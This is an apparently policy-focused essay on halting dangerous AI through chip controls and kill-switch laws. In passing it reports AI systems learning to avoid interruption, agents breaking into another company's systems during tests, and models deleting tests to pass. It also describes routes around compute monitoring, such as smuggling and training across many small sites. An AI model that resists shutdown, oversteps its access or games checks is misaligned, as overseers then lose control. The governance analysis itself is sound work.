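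Starting early is not enough, because a system that keeps learning while it works can also learn to avoid interruptions. Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a robot that people have had to bring in from the rain. It may learn to stay inside even when its task requires going out, or to keep people from interrupting it. Orseau and Armstrong found a way to prevent this in some forms of reinforcement learning. A developer would still need to test each new version, and to retest any system that learns in use, because a system's stopping when told to at release is weak evidence that it will still do so a year later.

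## Halting development everywhere through control of chips

A system that does not resist being stopped is useful only if somebody decides to stop it. A worldwide halt would have to cover developers who would rather continue, some of them in countries that distrust each other. Most plans for a halt therefore rely on controlling chips, which are much harder to copy or hide than software and ideas.

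### Why chips are the point of control

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips working together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, argues that this makes limits on training practical to verify.

Few companies sell these chips. Analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, a unit named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for the five companies in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came second with 976,000.

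The buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are American, so the US government could reach most of the world's AI compute by giving them orders. An order to the leading AI developers would reach less of it. The estimates for five of these developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, around 40% of the world total at the time.

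Large clusters are also hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. All the world's AI chips together needed a little over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

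### What a halt needs

A government that wants to halt development has to know where the chips are and what they are doing. It must be able to switch them off, prove to its rivals that it has done so, and act against anyone who cheats. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists 35 measures that could help and grades how ready the technology for each was in July 2025. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means engineers still have significant work to do, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

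| Capacity | Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Track shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Locating chips | Have the chips verify their own location | Low |
| Monitoring and switching off | Monitor or restrict use at the data centre | High |
| Monitoring and switching off | Monitor or restrict use through functions in the chip | Low |
| Verifying | Inspect data centres periodically | High |
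| Verifying | Check that new chips contain the agreed mechanisms | Low |
| Enforcing | Restrict chipmaking equipment and materials | Medium |

People could carry out most of the measures graded "high" with paperwork, site visits and circuit breakers, while most of those graded "low" depend on chips that can restrict their own use. But a high grade does not mean that anyone has set the measure up. At the end of 2026, manufacturers have sales records and the United States has export controls, but no treaty limits training and no international inspectors visit AI data centres.

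Governments could set up the manual measures later if they had months or years. They could not hire and train inspectors and negotiate access to each other's data centres during a week-long emergency.

One plan that needs much less monitoring is for governments to stop the production of new AI chips. These chips come from a few dozen advanced factories, and rivals could check satellite images and electricity use to confirm that the factories had closed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips. However, the plan works only if the world does not yet have enough chips to train a dangerous system, so it becomes less useful with each year of production.

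### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

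The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform up to about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, and real training might achieve half that. At that rate, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. A private owner could therefore run small experiments but would struggle to train a prohibited model.

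Intelligence agencies and police would have to find the existing chips by combining sales records, power consumption data, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reject the much easier option of fitting controls only to new chips and letting the old ones become obsolete, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also expect voluntary declarations to fail, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

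Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. They would mainly check whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. The United States and China would lead a council that governs the agreement. Members could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and eventually disrupt the forbidden work by other means.

The agreement has to cover nearly everyone because developers outside it would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last six months before the nearest Chinese company reached the same level. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

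They believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist. They also acknowledge the risk that a country could leave the agreement and quickly start a forbidden training run on the surviving chips. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

### Controls inside the chips

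Mechanisms built into chips could eventually do some of the inspectors' work. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced the idea of "on-chip governance". It proposes that exported chips need an operating licence, which the issuer could stop renewing if the owner broke the terms of the export permit.

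CNAS recommends introducing this in stages, starting with updates to firmware, the basic software that controls a device. A firmware licence is the quickest version to deploy because it needs no new chip. But an owner may refuse to install the update, and a skilled attacker with physical access may need to defeat only one component. The off-switch design described earlier, with thousands of separate circuits, is meant to remove that single weak point.

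How secure the mechanism must be depends on who has the chip. CNAS distinguishes settings that are minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. A cloud company that follows the law needs little more than a reminder, while a smuggler may tamper with a chip in secret. A government that has abandoned a treaty can openly assign its best engineers to defeat the mechanism on thousands of chips. For a worldwide halt, the mechanism has to withstand such a government, or at least delay it long enough for others to respond.

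The length of a licence determines how quickly chips stop once the issuer ends renewals. If licences last 90 days, some chips will keep working for almost three months. If they last one day, the chips stop quickly, but a two-day failure at the issuer would also shut down every hospital and bank that depends on the chips. Licences are therefore better suited to a planned halt than to stopping an escaped agent, unless people accept the risk of short licences.

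Later work aims at more flexible rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British funding agency ARIA, describes a security system called flexHEG. In the basic design, as explained in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a tamper-proof box contains the AI chip and a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor can prove that the chip has obeyed the rules without revealing what the chip's owner was working on.

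Such a device could limit the total FLOP in a training run or the size of a dataset, or require an unexpired licence, according to the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024). Governments could change the rules later without replacing the chips, which partly answers the worry that an early stop button will be the wrong one. Engineers might also be able to add the device to existing hardware, an option that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers alongside new chips. But flexHEG was still a concept in 2025, so a government could not simply order it.

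Nvidia's release schedule gives a rough idea of how long new circuits would take. Epoch AI's sales data show the first H100 shipments in the third quarter of 2022 and the first shipments of the B200, from the next generation, in the fourth quarter of 2024. The Rubin generation followed in 2026. If a mechanism misses one design, it may have to wait about two years for the next. The following building times are guesses on that basis, and assume that governments have already decided to act:

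| Control | Rough building time |
|---|---|
| Shipment records and inspections | Several months to a year |
| Location software on existing chips | About a year, including the rules |
| Operating licence in firmware | One to two years |
| New circuits in the chip | Two to four years until the first chips ship |

All of these are too slow for an emergency that has already begun, but five years' warning would leave time for any of them.

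### American law on locating chips

Locating chips is the capacity closest to being required by law in the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular way to check where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could not pass off a chip in Shenzhen as one in Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply is less conclusive, because the network may be busy.

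Companies have used the technique commercially, and researchers have demonstrated it on H100s, so MIRI's "low" grade for it may already be too pessimistic.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts differ on what that version required. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from another House committee, reports that it required location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that lawmakers chose lighter regulation and did not force companies to include location tracking or a way to disable chips remotely.

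In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. The Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The choice between the two may matter, since a company might comply by keeping better records instead of tracking chips. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass as high as 65%. That estimate now looks cautious, because Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century.

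An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. Nvidia could evidently do more than the group had suggested once it was under enough pressure.

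Even so, the law has been slow. The March version gave the Commerce Department a year to finalise its reporting rules. If the final law does the same, the rules may not be ready until the end of 2027, two and a half years after Cotton introduced the bill. The rules would cover only exported chips, and it is possible to know where a chip is without knowing what it is running or being able to switch it off.

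### What a delay does to the numbers

Suppose every AI chip sold after some date contains a working control, and chips sold earlier do not. If total compute grows by a factor of g each year, delaying that date by t years multiplies the compute without the control by g^t. Once chips with the control start to ship, the older chips' share of all compute falls to 1/g^s after s years, as long as none of them wears out.

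If total compute grows 2.5 times a year, a three-year delay in adding controls to chips leaves about 16 times as much compute without them. But two years after chips with controls begin to ship, the older chips make up only 16% of total compute.

Epoch AI's figure of 2.5 is for the computing power added each quarter. Its latest estimate for total capacity, published in its *Data Insights* in November 2026, is growth of 2.6 times in a year. Epoch AI thinks total capacity grew faster in 2025, when it tripled.

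| Yearly growth | Unequipped compute after a three-year delay | Old chips' share two years after equipped chips begin to ship |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 15.6 times as much | 16% |
| 2.6 times | 17.6 times as much | 15% |
| 3 times | 27 times as much | 11% |

Even after rapid growth has reduced the old stock to 15% of the total, that is still a lot of chips, so the last column is a weaker argument for waiting than it seems on its own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, it would reach about 39 million by the end of 2026. If one chip in a thousand escaped monitoring, a developer who gathered them in one place would have the equivalent of 39,000 H100s. At half their top speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in a month, 100 times the treaty's upper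 limit.

Such a site would not be easy to hide. If its chips were H100s, they would draw about 27 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a data centre typically uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. But inspectors would have to find it among many legitimate data centres of similar size.

Better algorithms make old chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same chips could do the work of 27 times as many after three years. The total computing power of chips also grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, so a three-year delay leaves unequipped chips that can do about 475 times as much dangerous training as today's.

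The improvement also continues after equipped chips begin to ship. The last column below shows how far the treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to keep the same protection:

| Years after equipped chips begin to ship | Old chips' share of compute | Training the old chips can do, compared with year 0 | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 38% | 3 | 5.3 |
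| 2 | 15% | 9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6% | 27 | 0.6 |

Chips also wear out, which the table does not account for. Epoch AI says they generally last several years. If half the old chips had failed by year 3, the remaining stock could still do more than 13 times as much computation as the stock in year 0.

After about three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit, and ordinary computers would later exceed it too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. A halt based on chips would then be impossible, which supports the strongest reading of the argument.

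But the date is very uncertain. MIRI set its threshold low on purpose, and nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. If training one takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, the limit could start at 16,000 chips and would take about nine years to fall below one chip. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

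This is why the draft treaty also restricts research on AI algorithms, which its authors call controversial and normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Controls on chips would only delay the danger unless these restrictions worked. If they did, the old chips would stop becoming more dangerous, and a late start would mainly cost more.

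### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Smugglers already get around much simpler controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At Epoch AI's price of $25,000 each, $3 billion would buy 120,000 H100s. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, and that the shell companies involved disappear.

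This would be less than 1% of the stock that Epoch AI counted in January. An export control that lets 1% through may still slow a rival down, but under a halt the same leak could be enough for a forbidden training run. Better tracking would not recover chips that have already disappeared. A built-in licence would make a smuggled chip useless once the licence expired, unless the smuggler could defeat it. But the mechanism has to be in the chip before it is smuggled, which is a strong argument for starting early on these chips.

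China also makes its own chips, and an American law cannot require a mechanism in them. So far it makes relatively few. Huawei accounted for 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the total for the five large sellers. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

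Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 two years earlier, according to Epoch AI estimates quoted in *Weekly* (2026). These figures include foreign chips but exclude smuggled ones and computers that Chinese companies use abroad. Their stock has grown about 2.2-fold a year, somewhat more slowly than the world's, so American control of the supply does not yet seem to be weakening. But Chinese companies already have far more chips than a forbidden training run would need. Without China's agreement, the United States could only delay a rival. If China agreed, inspectors could visit Huawei's factories as well as the plants that make Nvidia's chips, so a halt depends more on the talks between the two governments than on any particular mechanism.

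### Many small clusters

A developer could also try to avoid inspection by training one model across many small sites connected over the internet, which is a serious problem for the treaty. Eight sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, if slow connections did not delay the training. The chips would cost around $4 million. Each site would be within the treaty's limit, although the training run would be illegal.

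In practice, slow connections would make training less efficient, because the sites have to exchange results as they train. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be smaller than several that anyone can already download, so one violation at that level might do little harm. To reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time, the developer would need about 800 sites and $400 million of chips. Somebody would probably notice purchases on that scale if sellers had to report every chip.

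Better algorithms weaken this defence too. If they keep improving at the past rate, in four years the 10^26 project would need about ten sites. Governments would then have to monitor very small groups of chips, or rely on chips designed not to work in an unauthorised cluster. The second option intrudes less on ordinary owners but needs the hardware that takes longest to build.

### Who controls the licence

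Whoever can shut down dangerous AI training in another country may also be able to shut down its hospitals' computers, or use the threat to win a trade dispute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which the United States races to develop advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. A chip licence that only the US government can renew would be as useful for that plan as for a halt.

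Some mechanisms are riskier than others. CNAS gives Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as an example of a reliable mechanism that protects customers' privacy. The Secure Enclave accepts only legitimate software, which also helps deter theft. The Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device designed by the US National Security Agency, would have let the government decode private calls, and few people wanted to buy it.

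The flexHEG proposal suggests that several countries could agree on the rules and use cryptography to ensure that chips accept only those rules. Neither the United States nor China could then add a restriction on its own. But if every country had to approve each renewal, any one of them could stop everyone's chips by refusing. Renewing licences automatically unless several countries agreed to stop them would be safer, though a halt would take longer.

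Countries would also have to trust the chips. An American factory could claim to have built the shared design while adding a secret off switch, so buyers would want to inspect the design and test samples. MIRI's researchers rate as "low" the ability to check that new chips meet such a specification. Governments may find these checks easier to negotiate before millions of chips with an American-controlled licence are in use, because buyers who came to distrust that licence would be unlikely to welcome its replacement.

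## Laws that would require a stop button, and powers that already exist

New chips take years to reach data centres, but lawmakers could act much sooner on the models that developers run themselves. They could require each company to have a working way to shut down its models, and could decide which officials may order a shutdown. Several lawmakers tried to do this in 2026, and the US government used an export law for a similar purpose.

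### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these proposals. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the U.S. Congress on July 23 as H.R. 9917.

The bill applies to a company that runs a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices.

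If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours. At half its top speed, the chip could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations in that time, 180 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If the rental price fell to $1, the threshold in operations would double without any change to the law. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so more dangerous models could fall below the threshold over time. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

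Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each company to be able to:

- stop inference
- cut off all users
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a service that depends on it to an earlier version.

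Most large developers can probably do much of this already, so 90 days may be enough. But the agency would have 180 days to publish voluntary shutdown standards, so companies might have to comply three months before they knew what the government considered good practice. The bill would require the government to verify a shutdown after ordering one, but it would not require drills or any other test of the mechanism beforehand.

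The bill is also lenient when the mechanism fails, because a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, the agent kept running for about two and a half hours. Under the bill, a company with a similar failure might avoid any penalty by repairing the mechanism in time. This allowance is better suited to late paperwork than to a stop mechanism, which has to work the first time.

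The Secretary could order a shutdown, or something milder, after a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
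- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by getting access to its own weights without permission.

The Secretary can issue orders only after a covered incident has occurred. If a company's tests reveal that its new model can help amateurs design a dangerous virus, and the company sells it anyway, the Secretary cannot order anything until something goes wrong. The bill mentions credible risk only as something to consider when writing the companies' duties, but some supporters describe broader powers. In Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

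Officials would not have to wait for deaths, because three of the four kinds of incident require no damage. If a model disabled its monitoring, the Secretary could order a shutdown the same day, provided somebody had told the government. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on July 20, so a report on that schedule could have arrived as late as August 4.

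A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, keep the weights and the records of what the system did, and notify users where it can. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force in the meantime. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

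Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. A developer with $40 billion of annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it might prefer to pay the fines for a while rather than comply. The Attorney General could then ask a court to enforce the order, and court enforcement would be harder to treat as a business expense than a fine.

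The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

### Three cases that test the wording

The exception for structured testing matters most for an escape like July's. The posted text of Lieu's bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so its drafters probably did not know about the incident. By July 23, Lieu's office was presenting the bill as a response to it.

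The bill makes an exception for red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave) and "other structured testing". Whether the exception covers what OpenAI's agents did depends on where a test ends. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests, so a company could argue that everything they did was structured testing. The government could reply that breaking into another company's systems is outside any test, whatever the agents were doing when they started. The definition of red-teaming supports the government because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

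Congress could settle this by adding one sentence that ends the exception as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. The Secretary's duty to update definitions would not be enough, because it covers companies and systems but not incidents.

It is unclear whether the bill covers a model that only its developer uses. On a broad reading, a company that sells one large model becomes a covered company, and its duties extend to any other system that cost enough to develop, including unreleased ones. On a narrow reading, the company has duties only for systems that it offers to others and that earn enough money. The narrow reading would exclude the July research model even if the testing exception did not apply.

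Under the narrow reading, a developer might also have no duties for a model released in July 2027 until 2028, because the model earned nothing in 2026. By then, a successor may already have replaced it. The Secretary could prevent this by defining covered companies by their total AI revenue. Even the broad reading leaves out a well-funded laboratory that keeps its only model for its own research, since it offers nothing to anyone and has no sales.

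It is unclear what compliance would mean for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot stop inference on other people's computers. If the duty applied to copies on those computers, no covered company could legally publish the weights of a large model. If it applied only to copies on the developer's own servers, the company could comply while thousands of other copies kept running. When updating the definitions, the Secretary has to consider how companies make weights available, so an agency could end up deciding whether large American companies may release such models.

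The bill could still reach some outside copies. A cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting somebody else's open-weight model would have to be able to switch it off. A Chinese developer with no American business would be much harder to reach. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

### Kennedy's bill and Paul's objection

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. According to Anews, it would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but the developer would decide when to use it.

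This lets the developer act without first explaining the problem to a government department, and nobody in Washington could use the law to close a service for political reasons. But the developer has the most to lose from a shutdown, and its staff may overlook the danger, as OpenAI's did for weeks. If the law only sets a condition on sales, it also would not cover a model the developer uses only internally.

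On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards.

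Kennedy rejected the committee because another study could cause further delay. He called his bill imperfect but necessary and complained that lawmakers would never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. The episode is weak evidence of the Senate's overall view because there was no vote. Kennedy could still try to pass the bill through a committee and an ordinary vote, but it faces the same January deadline as Lieu's.

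Paul is right that the scope needs care. The revenue and compute thresholds in Lieu's bill would exclude a small medical software company, but the bill also covers companies that operate a system built on a frontier model. A firm that earned $500 million from prescription software built on such a model could have to maintain a way to shut it down. A shutdown need not endanger patients if pharmacists can go back to an earlier version or to their own checks. The bill requires the Secretary to consider such backups, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

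His argument for studying the technology first is less convincing. A committee could learn a good deal about which systems a law should cover, but much less about whether a particular company can shut down its models, because finding that out requires a test. Congress could require companies to run shutdown tests and report the results while the committee studied the other questions. It could also give the committee a deadline, as California did with its own study that month.

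### California's change of mind

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. The requirement would have covered both training and use, but only for models the developer controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability for their customers' models.

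Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. In a passage quoted by the California Assembly, he also insisted that any solution be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In 2025 he instead signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on transparency.

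The incidents of summer 2026 changed Governor Newsom's position. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) describes his response as a revival of parts of the bill he had vetoed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, gave officials until November 16 to advise on several changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models. An independent organisation would have to keep verifying that the switch worked. The officials' advice was to cover technical feasibility and likely effectiveness, so they could conclude that a switch would not work.

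*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* proposes letting state officials order a halt to a model if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

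Unlike Lieu's bill, this would let officials act before an incident, so they could stop the company with the virus-designing model if the threat was imminent. But the threshold for harm may be higher. According to the news site CalMatters, California law currently defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. The federal bill's threshold is ten deaths or $100 million.

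Developers would have to act first, and according to Al Bayan, the state would step in only if they could not or would not contain a grave danger. They would need containment plans, agreed with their cloud providers, for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. They would also have to report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and within 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. Under the 48-hour rule, California would have heard about July's attack by July 22.

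The independent tests are the most useful addition because they could reveal a broken stop mechanism before anyone needs it, but their value depends on the testers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The panel therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself and have the power to revoke their licences.

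The report says officials should treat a complete shutdown as a last resort. Since it also says that models on independent outside servers are hard to disable, the plan would work best for a model that only its developer and a few cloud companies run.

In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom promises that the state "isn't waiting until it is too late", but the recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, but an ordinary bill passed in September 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, almost 18 months after the July breach. A two-thirds majority could make it effective immediately. The independent tests would still have to wait for qualified testers, since the state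 has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving testers.

The two-year delay after the veto probably made little difference in July. OpenAI could already stop its tests and did so once it understood what was happening, so a law requiring that ability would not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face. The delay would have mattered more if the company had refused to stop. California's experience therefore supports the view that legal authority would come too slowly, but only for an emergency in which a company does not cooperate.

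### Britain's refusal

The British government rejected Sobel's proposal for ministerial shutdown powers partly because, it told Parliament, blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a British stop button alone. If an American company's model attacks British banks from a data centre in Virginia, a British minister cannot switch that data centre off.

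The minister could, however, shut down a compromised data centre in Britain, which was the amendment's main subject. A local order might protect other British systems even if copies kept running abroad. The government's argument is also much weaker in places where the developers are based. According to California's executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies have their headquarters in the state, so an order to those companies could affect users in every country.

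### Powers already in force

The US government has already interfered with access to frontier models without a new law, when it acted against Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. Congressman Ted Lieu's office says it did so because of their advanced hacking abilities, and claims that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". The office does not describe the terms of the order, how quickly access ended or what Anthropic had to do to restore it. Lieu sponsored the bill, so he has an interest in making existing law look inadequate.

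Export law can work quickly. The Commerce Department can send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence, and the requirement can apply as soon as the letter arrives. In August 2022, the department told Nvidia this way that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its best AI chips to China.

Export law is meant to control what reaches foreign countries and foreign citizens, and it fits AI services badly. An order that keeps a model from foreigners does not by itself stop Americans from using it or the developer from running it internally. If the company can't tell which users are foreign, its safest response may be to withdraw the model from everyone. The order would then have the effect of a shutdown order, although officials would have had to justify it on different grounds.

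Even if Congress passed Lieu's bill, officials might still have to use export law to deal with another model like Anthropic's. The concern about the Anthropic models was what they could do, and a dangerous ability is not a covered incident under the bill.

The June interruption is nevertheless the best evidence against the claim that governments must create a special legal power in advance, because they found the power they needed in an old law. The interruption supports only a limited conclusion, because the models were new commercial products on servers that the developer or its partners controlled, and nobody had to find an escaped copy or compel a company that refused to obey.

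*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state bills and foreign rules increasingly share requirements for developers, including written safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can act before an incident occurs, and it can evaluate a model for risks that could affect the whole EU.

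A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion of revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, which equals 60 days of the highest daily fine in Lieu's bill.

These powers are designed more for removing an unsafe product than for stopping an escaped agent. The Commission normally has to hear the company before acting, although it can move faster in an urgent case. An order to withdraw a model from the European market would not stop it from running in the United States. The rules also largely exclude models that a developer uses only for research before release, so they probably would not have covered the July research model. The Commission could order a developer to recall an open-weight model, but the developer could not retrieve the copies.

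### Who should hold the button

The proposals and existing powers give the decision to different people:

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Must an incident have occurred? | Does a challenge suspend the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Yes | A request to reconsider does not |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | No | No government order to challenge |
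| California's recommendations | State officials, if the company fails to act | No | Only if a court suspends it |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | No | Only if a court suspends it |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | No | Rarely, because court review is very limited |

California's arrangement seems the most sensible for an emergency, because the company can act quickly but can be overruled if it hesitates. It also lets several parties press the button, which makes a missed emergency less likely and a wrongful shutdown more likely. If a company, a state and the federal government each failed to act in half of all emergencies, and their failures were independent, all three would fail in one emergency in eight. But if each government had a 2% chance of issuing an unjustified order in a given year, the chance of at least one such order would be almost 4%.

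A government might misuse the power by closing a service that published embarrassing information before an election, punishing a company that had refused a military contract, or helping a competitor with better connections. It could also get much of the benefit without issuing an order. If a company knows that an official can switch off its main product tomorrow, a phone call may be enough to make it change how its model answers political questions.

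Lieu's bill offers only moderate protection against this. Frontier models often pursue goals that nobody intended, such as cheating on a programming task by deleting the tests. Read literally, the bill counts each case as a covered incident, so a hostile Secretary could usually find one easily. The order must be proportionate, but the Secretary who issues it also decides whether to reconsider it. A company could wait up to a week for that decision and, at $110 million a day, lose up to $770 million in revenue. The bill provides no compensation.

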